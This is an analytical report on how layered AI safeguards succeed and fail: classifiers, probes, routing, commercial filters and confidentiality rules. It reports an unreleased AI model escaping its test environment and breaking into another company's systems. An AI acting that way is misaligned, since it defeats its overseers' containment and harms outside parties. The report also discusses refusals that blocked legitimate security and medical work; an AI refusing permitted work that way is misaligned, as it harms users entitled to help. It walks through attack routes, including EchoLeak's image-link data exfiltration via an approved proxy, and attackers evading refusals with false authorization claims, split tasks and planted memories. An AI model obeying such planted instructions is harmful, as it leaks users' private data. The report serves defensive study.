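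Anthropic ran the new system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges that reached the second stage. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the separate classifiers in the later comparison refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The new system also refused slightly more than the cascade, which refused 0.036%. The clearer gain was in compute, which fell to about a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier used.

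Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak. The results for the four systems were:

| Design | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
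| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The intervals all overlap, and they assume that discoveries were independent. Together, the three joined designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The rate per query with separate classifiers was 2.3 times as high, but the interval for that ratio, about 0.9 to 6.5, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. All three joined designs had lower rates, which is encouraging, but each also used newer or larger models than the system with separate classifiers.

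Human red-teaming may also be a weak test. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an automated attacker that Anthropic built from Claude. In biology tests, it found more severe jailbreaks than human testers had in 23 of 24 combinations and matched them in the other. A system that withstood 1,700 hours of human effort could therefore do much worse against an automated attacker.

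### Results from other developers

Google also combines a probe with a language model, but the language model judges only prompts with intermediate probe scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied this cascade on prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Prompts with very low scores pass, and the system can block those with very high scores without consulting the language model. The cascade can therefore catch attacks that the language model alone would miss.

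The best combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash judging alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Of its two parts, the selected probe was better at catching known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% of those prompts compared with Flash's 8.7%. But when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%.

These probes read only prompts, so the study doesn't test the benefit of reading prompts and answers together. It does show that a classifier can miss an attack even when it has the relevant text. One common type of probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, apparently because averaging diluted the signal. Changing how the probe combined its scores reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 3%. An exchange classifier faces a similar problem when it has to connect one line of an answer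 with a few words from much earlier in the conversation. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Reflection AI, another developer, built a probe that reads both sides of a conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. The probe carries information forward from earlier messages, so each score reflects the conversation so far. It applies one threshold to the user's requests and another to the model's assistance, because harmless examples of the two tend to get different scores.

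The researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against the unmonitored model. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. The improvement was smaller when counted by harmful behavior, with the number that had at least one successful attack falling from 77 of 88 to 16. The count by behavior matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. These attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so an adaptive attack would probably do better.

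Reading the context can also make a classifier more likely to flag harmless text. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into short passages and labeled them separately. Their probe flagged 0.8% of harmless passages in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of harmless passages in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. Some of the flagged passages may have been mislabeled, since many looked harmful when the researchers inspected them. The rest would be a problem, because a system that keeps flagging after a harmful request may block the model's refusal or a safe alternative.

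Anthropic has gone further by having the guarded model judge its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers that asks it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the judge is the same model, it should be able to decode any encoding the model used. But a prompt that gets the model to answer might also get it to rate the answer as harmless. Anthropic uses these assessments as an additional layer and reports that they have revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

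### What joining layers gives up

McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers out of their pipelines because one jailbreak might fool both the exchange classifier and the input filter. The same concern applies when a single exchange classifier replaces the input and output filters, since text that makes it misjudge the prompt may also make it misjudge everything that follows.

Two independent filters that each miss one in ten harmful texts would together miss only one in 100. A single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, with the same miss rate, could let one in ten through. Repeating its checks helps little if it makes the same mistake each time.

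The better arrangement therefore depends on how attacks get through. Joining the layers helps when the output filter lacked information, but it can hurt when the attacker can manipulate the classifier itself. Anthropic's red-teaming found fewer attacks after the change, which suggests that missing information was the larger weakness against those attackers. The outside experts who broke the cascade used automated tools, which are well suited to searching for text that manipulates a classifier. The footnote doesn't describe their methods, so it's unclear whether they searched for such text.

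The probe restores some diversity, because it reads the guarded model's activations while the external classifier reads text. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. But in experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that a search had optimized against it, though their model was much smaller and older. The two parts of Anthropic's system also share training data, and another of the company's classifiers supplied the probe's training labels. If that classifier consistently mislabeled one kind of attack, the probe could have learned the same mistake.

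The probe also has a great deal of influence, because an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the external classifier. Above that threshold, the system averages the two scores, so a low score from either part can outweigh a high one from the other.

A developer could instead keep a separate output filter behind the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier would catch answers that make sense only with the prompt, and the output filter would still judge plainly harmful answers without reading the attacker's prompt. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested the exchange classifier without it, to keep the system simple. The extra filter would take more compute and, at the same thresholds, could increase refusals but not reduce them. Their results don't show how many of the remaining attacks it would stop.

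## Attacks on layered defenses in deployed products

Most of the studies so far tested whether users can get harmful text out of a model. Many products also connect the model to email, files and the web. An outsider can then plant instructions in something the model will read, and the model's answer can trigger actions in other software. The layers guarding against this include ordinary security controls, such as a browser's rules about which sites it may contact.

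### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. When an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve an email the attacker had sent earlier, along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to write confidential details into a web address and use that address as the source of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

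Four protections should have prevented this:

| Protection | What it was meant to stop | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Outside text that gives the model instructions | Such text looks as if it addresses an AI |
| Link removal | Answers that link to outside websites | Links appear only in the usual notation |
| Browser's list of approved image sources | Images from unapproved sites | A request to an approved site goes no further |
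| Source references | Answers whose origin the user can't check | The model cites an email even if the email asks it not to |

The email never mentioned AI and read like instructions to the employee. Offices send many such emails, so a stricter threshold would probably have blocked ordinary mail too.

The link filter failed for a different reason. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that the user's software converts into links and images. Markdown has several ways to write a link. The filter recognized only the most common one, but the software that displayed the answer could process the others. The network monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested had the same weakness. Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE puts EchoLeak in a category that fits this step well, for output that reaches another component with its special characters still active.

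The browser's list of approved sites stopped the attack for a while. The researchers then searched those sites for one that would forward a request. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. A Microsoft Teams service required no invitation and would fetch content from any address it received. The list allowed the browser to contact this Microsoft site, which then contacted the attacker.

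These protections differed greatly, which should have made them unlikely to fail together by chance. But the researchers could bypass them one at a time. Getting past the classifier and the link filter was enough for an attack that needed one click, which they then improved. The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues, and the weaknesses they found in Opus 4 and GPT-5, had relied on the same kind of partial success.

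### How Microsoft fixed it

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on June 11. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to the notice, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and users didn't need to do anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, describes some of the changes. Copilot began stripping embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. The case study relies on public information, and its predictions about other defenses are untested. Reddy and Gujral expect that labeling outside text as untrusted would make the model less likely to follow it, but wouldn't reliably stop the automatic leak. They expect a stricter list of allowed image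 sources to stop the leak even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft (2025) draws a related distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defenses against such attacks. Its classifiers and its instructions to the model are probabilistic, so they reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but can miss some. A deterministic defense, such as access permissions or a block on a known route for leaking data, guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. Microsoft says it assumes that some injections will succeed and designs its systems so that those injections do no harm.

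That principle is sound, but EchoLeak shows that a guarantee can be narrow. The link filter and the browser's list were both deterministic, but the filter covered only one notation and the list covered only the first site the browser contacted. Someone has to check that the rules together cover every route out of the system, including routes through services that other teams run.

The alternative is to remove one of the conditions the attack needs. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that never reads outside email while working with internal files would not have leaked them this way, but it would be less useful, since employees often want answers that draw on both.

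A similar flaw in ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, shows why it matters where a layer runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email could lead ChatGPT's research agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. Because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have found no trace of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

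### Routing between models

Some products have several models and a router, the part of the wrapper that decides which model answers. A router can save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. If the models differ in what they refuse, the router may also determine whether a harmful request gets an answer.

Suppose the school's cookery assistant has two models. The main one supplies a recipe for 1% of forbidden requests and the cheap one for 20%. If $w_i$ is the share of these requests that goes to model $i$ and $s_i$ is that model's rate of harmful answers, the overall rate is

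$$\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

With 5% of requests going to the cheap model, the average rate is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20$, or about 2%. But a pupil who discovers that short, simple questions always go to the cheap model can get a recipe 20% of the time. For someone who can control the route, the success rate is the maximum of the $s_i$, which is the weakest model's rate.

Anthropic's router for Claude Fable 5 works in the opposite direction, sending suspicious requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained at launch that an answer from Opus carried less risk because the danger came from abilities that earlier models lacked. Someone who wants Fable's help with a cyberattack therefore has to avoid triggering the switch. Protection against misuse of Fable's extra abilities depends mainly on the classifiers that decide when to switch.

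The design still requires the fallback model to be safe enough by itself. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. By autumn 2026, biology and chemistry requests fell back to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still fell back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on models working as agents, the model behind Fable 5 was about as resistant as Opus 4.8. Those tests are more relevant to planted instructions like EchoLeak's than to whether a model will help a malicious user.

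A router also has to examine everything the model will read. Fable's classifiers check the user's message, files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. This closes a gap that an attacker could use, but it also lets text the user didn't write trigger a switch.

Every route to the model also needs equivalent protection. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, in its own apps and developer platform, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. If an update makes a classifier stricter, an attacker can use a platform that doesn't have it yet. If the update only removes false alarms, the slower platforms are no less protected, but their customers get more refusals until it arrives.

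Developers who use Fable through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping instead of an answer. Their software could then send the same request to another company's model, whose safeguards Anthropic doesn't control.

Routing can also make a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (deeplearning.ai) reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Safety tests have the same problem, since the other model might be partly responsible for a low rate of harmful answers. Anthropic at first limited some requests about AI development without telling users. After researchers complained, it told Fortune (2026) that these requests would also visibly switch to Opus 4.8.

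### Outside tests of Fable's safeguards

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 includes results from several groups of testers. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing.

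These results fit the pattern in the pipeline experiments, where ready-made attacks failed but skilled people who adapted their methods got further. The institute's result is hard to interpret precisely, because it was progress towards a universal jailbreak rather than a finished one, and a brief test gives little idea of what a longer test would find. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

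Charging for blocked requests is one way to raise the cost of a long automated search. Anthropic bills customers when its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers stop a request before any answer appears. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, because the billed categories have the fewest false alarms.

### Three commercial guardrails compared

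Many companies rent a model from a cloud platform and use the filters that come with it. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large, unnamed platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products.

The researchers used the same language model on all three platforms and turned on every relevant filter at its strictest setting. They then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. They chose the jailbreaks from a public collection of 300, keeping those that human reviewers had judged successful in earlier tests. They finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the results don't describe the platforms' current filters.

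| Platform | Jailbreaks the input filter missed | Harmless prompts the input filter blocked | Jailbreak answers the output filter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 123 (47%) | 1 of 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 of 123 (9%) | 6 of 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 of 123 (7%) | 131 of 1,000 | 0 |

Platforms 2 and 3 missed almost the same number of jailbreaks, but Platform 3 raised about 22 times as many false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. At least on these prompts, its extra strictness therefore added many refusals but hardly any protection.

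The output filters blocked very few answers, perhaps mostly because of the model's own refusals. Unit 42 explains that the model often refused jailbreaks that had passed the input filter, which left the output filter nothing to block. In the test with only output filters running, Platform 1's filter blocked 2 answers to 123 jailbreaks. The filter missed nothing if the model refused the other 121, but it missed 98% of the harmful answers if the model complied with all of them. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the number of blocked answers doesn't measure the filter's quality.

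Unit 42 found harmful answers that the output filters let through. A customer who replaced the model with one that refuses less would depend more on those filters, even though the settings had not changed.

The names of the settings can cause a mismatch. On these platforms, "low" commonly means low tolerance for risk and is the strictest level, so a customer who chooses "high" expecting strong protection may get the most lenient level.

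### What attackers typed

Most of the attacks so far took skill or a long automated search. In August 2026, Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, published evidence that many real attackers need neither. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor store a record of prompts on the user's computer. Talos collected these records from people who appeared to be using AI for crime and from others whose purpose was less clear.

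Talos found that attackers often claimed to own the system they wanted to attack, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, and the model complied without checking. It found no elaborate encodings. One person building a tool to flood websites with traffic claimed to be testing a home network. The model's objections grew stronger as signs appeared that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs belonging to other people, but by then it had already written the basic tool.

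This is evidence against the idea that attackers get through mainly by exploiting differences between layers. A filter and a model can read a plain claim of permission equally well, but neither can determine from the text whether it is true, so a second classifier that reads the same text would add little. A provider could instead verify who its users are and what they are authorized to test, as programs that give approved researchers wider access try to do.

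Other records do involve a mismatch, because a layer checks a single request while the harm comes from a larger operation. Some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided intrusions among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign of resistance from the models, and it found evidence of successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia.

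Another attacker wrote a general claim of authorization into the assistant's stored memory, so that it applied to every later session. A check of only the latest message would miss the claim. Fable's classifiers also examine stored memories, though a false claim there could still cause a classification error.

Models firmly refused some requests. One declined to run an attack program against a working website and asked for written authorization. But in other conversations with the same person, a short claim of ownership was enough to start password attacks. A log of one attack recorded about 1.9 million guesses and no successful login, so getting past a safeguard doesn't always lead to harm.

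When a model refused to search for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, one attacker switched to a model without safeguards. The attacker's agent then copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. In effect, the attacker did the job of a router by choosing which model handled the request. A provider can't control this choice even if it makes all its own models equally safe, but its safeguards can deny the attacker a more capable model.

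Talos doesn't give the number of records it examined or the share of requests that succeeded. The collection also overrepresents people who left their files where others could find them. Careful attackers may use more sophisticated methods and leave fewer traces, and people who gave up after a refusal may have left little to find. The findings mostly concern hacking and fraud, where the same request can come from a criminal or a legitimate tester. They are weaker evidence about requests for weapons, which fewer people have a lawful reason to make. The prompts and answers don't show which layers a provider was running, so a successful request can't be blamed on a particular filter.

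### How often such attacks happen

EchoLeak is one confirmed vulnerability with no known victims. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures how often anyone exploited the flaw.

Lists of vulnerabilities don't provide that figure either. Microsoft published at least two more notices about information leaks in Copilot in 2026, one of them numbered CVE-2026-26129. In the other, Microsoft says it had already fixed the problem and issued the notice for transparency. The number of notices therefore depends partly on a company's policy about disclosing flaws that customers don't need to fix. Willison's website has 45 posts about attacks that leak data, but he collects examples that interest him and doesn't count attempts.

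If ten successful attacks become public in a year, the true total could be ten, or about 1,000 if only one in a hundred becomes public. Estimating a success rate also requires the number of attempts, including those that the layers stopped. Even when a company truthfully says it knows of no victims, it can only count the attacks it is able to detect, and ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the victim's own systems.

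People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method had only got the model to continue after a refusal and had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore didn't count it as a jailbreak of the safety system. The researcher may have shown that one layer failed without showing that the whole pipeline did. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which could make such claims easier to compare.

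Providers are in the best position to measure how often these attacks occur, because their records can include blocked requests as well as successful ones. A useful count would include how many attempts reached each layer, how many that layer stopped, and how many harmful answers the provider discovered only later. It would still miss attacks that nobody recognized.

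## Accidental failures between layers

Layers can also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. Some of these failures are bugs, in which one layer doesn't do what its builders intended, and repairing that layer fixes the problem. Others are mismatches, in which every layer can work as intended but the combination still lets something harmful through or blocks something harmless. Since a mismatch has no faulty layer to repair, someone first has to decide how the layers should work together.

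### When the filter is down

Microsoft's Azure cloud service offers OpenAI's models with filters on both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, requests go through unfiltered if the filtering system is down or takes too long. Engineers call this failing open. The customer's software receives the answer with the code 200, which means success, whereas a system that fails closed would return an error and no answer.

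The response includes a warning in an object named "content_filter_results", but the success code and the field that records why the model stopped writing are the same as for an answer that passed the filters. A program that checks only those two values will therefore treat an unfiltered answer as safe. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the documentation, calls the object "content_filter_result", without the final "s". A program that looks for one spelling could miss a warning under the other.

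Microsoft documents this behavior and advises customers to check for the warning, so it isn't a bug. The gap opens when a developer skips that check, assuming that every successful answer has passed the filters.

Failing open keeps a product running. If a filter were unavailable 0.1% of the time, a system that failed closed would give no answers for about 43 minutes a month, and nearly all the people affected would have harmless questions.

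The cost in safety is larger than it looks when one outage stops both filters. Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful requests independently of the other, so that both miss 1%. If both are down together for a share $d$ of the time, the chance that a request passes both is

$$(1-d)\times 0.01 + d.$$

If filtering is down 0.5% of the time, the share of harmful requests that get past the filters rises by about half, from 1% to about 1.5%. The model's refusal training still works during an outage and should stop some of these requests. The service also skips filtering when the filter is slow, so unfiltered answers could be more common at busy times, and an attacker who could slow the filter could cause them deliberately.

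### A limit on one route to the model

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly through an account on the social network X. People can also use Grok through image-editing controls on X, a separate app and a website. In late December 2025, users began asking the X account to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualized images of women.

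Many of these users meant to humiliate someone, but they didn't have to defeat any safeguard. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out that simple requests worked.

X's first restriction, on about January 9, allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription. On X itself, according to TechSpot (2026), the restriction stopped free users only when they asked in a public reply. They could still edit images on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the mobile app.

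In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most bikini requests but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new restriction didn't cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

In samples collected by AI Forensics, the share of the account's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10%. The drop happened by January 13–14, around the time of the second announcement, so the subscriber limit or earlier unannounced changes probably caused much of it. Meanwhile, people were using Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image and video tool, to make far more explicit material.

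Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. That count doesn't show how many requests Grok refused. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, Grok refused and said xAI had blocked such images of real people. That single refusal and Grok's description of its own safeguards are weak evidence about whether every route to such images was blocked.

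Whether this was an accident is debatable. AI Forensics notes that xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, so the looser rules there were partly deliberate. But allowing adult content doesn't require allowing sexual images of real people without their consent. Leaving out the app and website defeated X's restriction if it was meant to protect the people in the photographs, but the restriction did roughly what the company wanted if it was meant only to keep such images off X's public pages.

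Two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's website had also continued to host sexualized images, citing a WIRED investigation that found dozens of highly sexualized creations among hundreds of public links.

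The law divided the routes in a similar way. AI Forensics explains that the European Union's rules for large online platforms applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom investigated X but, at that stage, not xAI. The law Ofcom enforces generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or the chatbot lets users share them with each other. A company responding only to these regulators would have had more reason to fix X than Grok's own app.

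Routes can also differ inside a business product. Klymok (2025), an Azure customer, attached a custom filter to a model and found that the filter didn't work as expected. A Microsoft moderator traced the problem to how the service applies filters when requests come through an agent.

### Confidential labels that Copilot ignored

EchoLeak required an outsider to send a crafted email, but Microsoft 365 Copilot has also mishandled confidential material without any attacker. Employees can mark an email with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential". An administrator can then write a rule in a separate data-loss-prevention system that makes Copilot skip items with that label.

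In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarizing labeled emails despite rules against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to work normally.

Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft issued its notice on February 3. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem but was still monitoring the rollout on February 19. It is unclear whether a software update caused the fault in January or the fault had existed for longer.

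Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The users had written the affected emails themselves. The access permissions had therefore worked, but they couldn't replace the broken rule, because permissions only control who can read an email. The rule was meant to keep the email out of Copilot even when the person asking had permission to read it.

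This was mainly a bug. The rule required Copilot to skip labeled emails, but the software failed to do so in two folders, and fixing it restored the protection. Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, tested the rule after the fix reached his organization. He sent a confidential message about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

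The same protection also has gaps when every component works as designed. Microsoft (2025) said in a June notice that the rule would apply only to emails sent on or after January 1, 2025, so Copilot can use a confidential email from 2024. An employee who sees the label on that email can't tell that the rule doesn't cover it.

A file can also be marked "Highly Confidential" when no rule for Copilot uses that label, as Bertram (2026) warns administrators in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*. Bertram lists citations, file titles and files uploaded with a prompt as leaks that remain even with a rule in place. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since extended another control, a label setting that now keeps marked files out of every content-analysis feature in Word, Excel and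 PowerPoint. The setting works only in supported versions, so an organization with older ones could still have uneven protection.

### Different definitions of harm

Two layers can both work reliably and still disagree because their builders defined harm differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured such disagreements over hate speech among Google's Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

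The researchers built sentences from interchangeable parts. Each began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase. Most sentences also ended with one of 70 calls for hostility or harm. Using every combination produced 958,500 hostile sentences. The paper gives the number of hostile phrases as 55, but this total corresponds to 54:

$$2 \times 125 \times 54 \times (70+1) = 958{,}500.$$

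The 1 in the formula stands for leaving out the final call. The researchers also made more than 375,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so harsher wording about some groups couldn't explain the differences between them.

Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average for hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. Two groups illustrate the pattern:

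| System | Hostile sentences about "woke people" | Hostile sentences about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service had the lowest score in the first column and the second-highest in the second. This would make sense if its definition of hate speech protects religion but not political attitudes. Mistral's service scored both groups almost equally.

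The researchers also inferred that the services use different thresholds, with OpenAI's flagging text that scores above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagging text above 0.629. A developer who switched services but kept the old threshold would therefore change how strict the filter was, perhaps without noticing.

The disagreement over definitions is clearer in positive sentences that contain a slur. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treats the slur as harmful in any context, while OpenAI's service gives more weight to the positive meaning. People disagree about this too, so more training data won't settle it until someone chooses a rule.

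Some of the measured disagreement may come from the test itself. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to learn each model's default definition. An operator who supplied one might get more consistent results. Perspective's scores measure toxicity, which the researchers treated as hate speech. Mistral Large often declined to score sentences with slurs. The sentences were also artificial and all in English. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that all five flagged too little implicit hate speech, which simple templates capture poorly.

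Fasching and Lelkes's results indicate what would happen if a developer combined two of these systems, although they tested each system separately and so don't show how often a pipeline would fail. If either system could block content on its own, Claude would block praise containing a slur, whatever OpenAI's service decided. If both had to agree to block it, the more permissive definition would apply. Either way, the developer would not have chosen the resulting policy directly.

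### Harmless users blocked by one layer

When any layer can block a request, the user has to satisfy every layer's definition of an acceptable request at once. Combining layers can also cause refusals that no layer would produce alone, an effect Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Customer complaints show how confusing this is, but not how often it happens.

Yoshioka (2025) turned off all of Azure's content filters but still received refusals to some short prompts. One prompt was the name of a Japanese sweet, dorayaki, which the service refused in one Japanese spelling and answered in another. A moderator suggested that the model itself was probably refusing, in which case no filter setting could have helped.

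Another customer reported on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the company's support forum, that the service was refusing requests to book medical appointments even with the filters at their least strict blocking level. One reply suggested trying an older model because the newest seemed more restrictive. An update to one layer can thus undo a setting the customer chose for another.

Customers can't always loosen the filters either. Azure requires Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely. A customer in the Microsoft Q&A thread *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems* applied for looser filters, but Microsoft rejected the application and said it wasn't accepting applications for the required customer status. Another customer in the thread said their work involved discussing content moderation, so prompts about harmful material were a normal part of the job.

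Security work causes the sharpest complaints, because defenders and attackers often need the same information. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's Talos group, argues that refusals slow defenders down during a live attack. He gives the example of a model that won't help an analyst decode malicious software, but he accepts that such safeguards make sense in ordinary business use.

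Bianco's main case is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response. Bianco thinks most organizations couldn't have switched so quickly, and he advises them to track refusals and keep a fallback model ready.

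The providers' case for strictness starts from the fact that they often can't tell who is asking. With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to be strict at launch because the model's new abilities could also help attackers. The tradeoff can be written as a simple comparison. Let $\pi$ be the share of similar requests that come from attackers, $H$ the harm that refusing one attacker would prevent, and $c$ the cost of refusing one legitimate user. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

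$$\pi H > (1-\pi)c.$$

If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, refusing them all is worthwhile only if refusing the attacker prevents more than 999 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user causes. That is plausible when the request is for a program that could disable many hospitals, but much less so when it is for an explanation of a well-known flaw.

Bianco in effect claims that $H$ is smaller than providers think, because attackers can switch to open models that refuse less. Talos's records only partly support him, because one attacker switched after a refusal but many others kept using mainstream models. If mainstream models are more useful to attackers than the alternatives, refusing still has some value. Checking who the user is would help with both problems, since it lowers $\pi$ among approved users and lets the provider be stricter with everyone else.

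### Tests that would have exposed each failure

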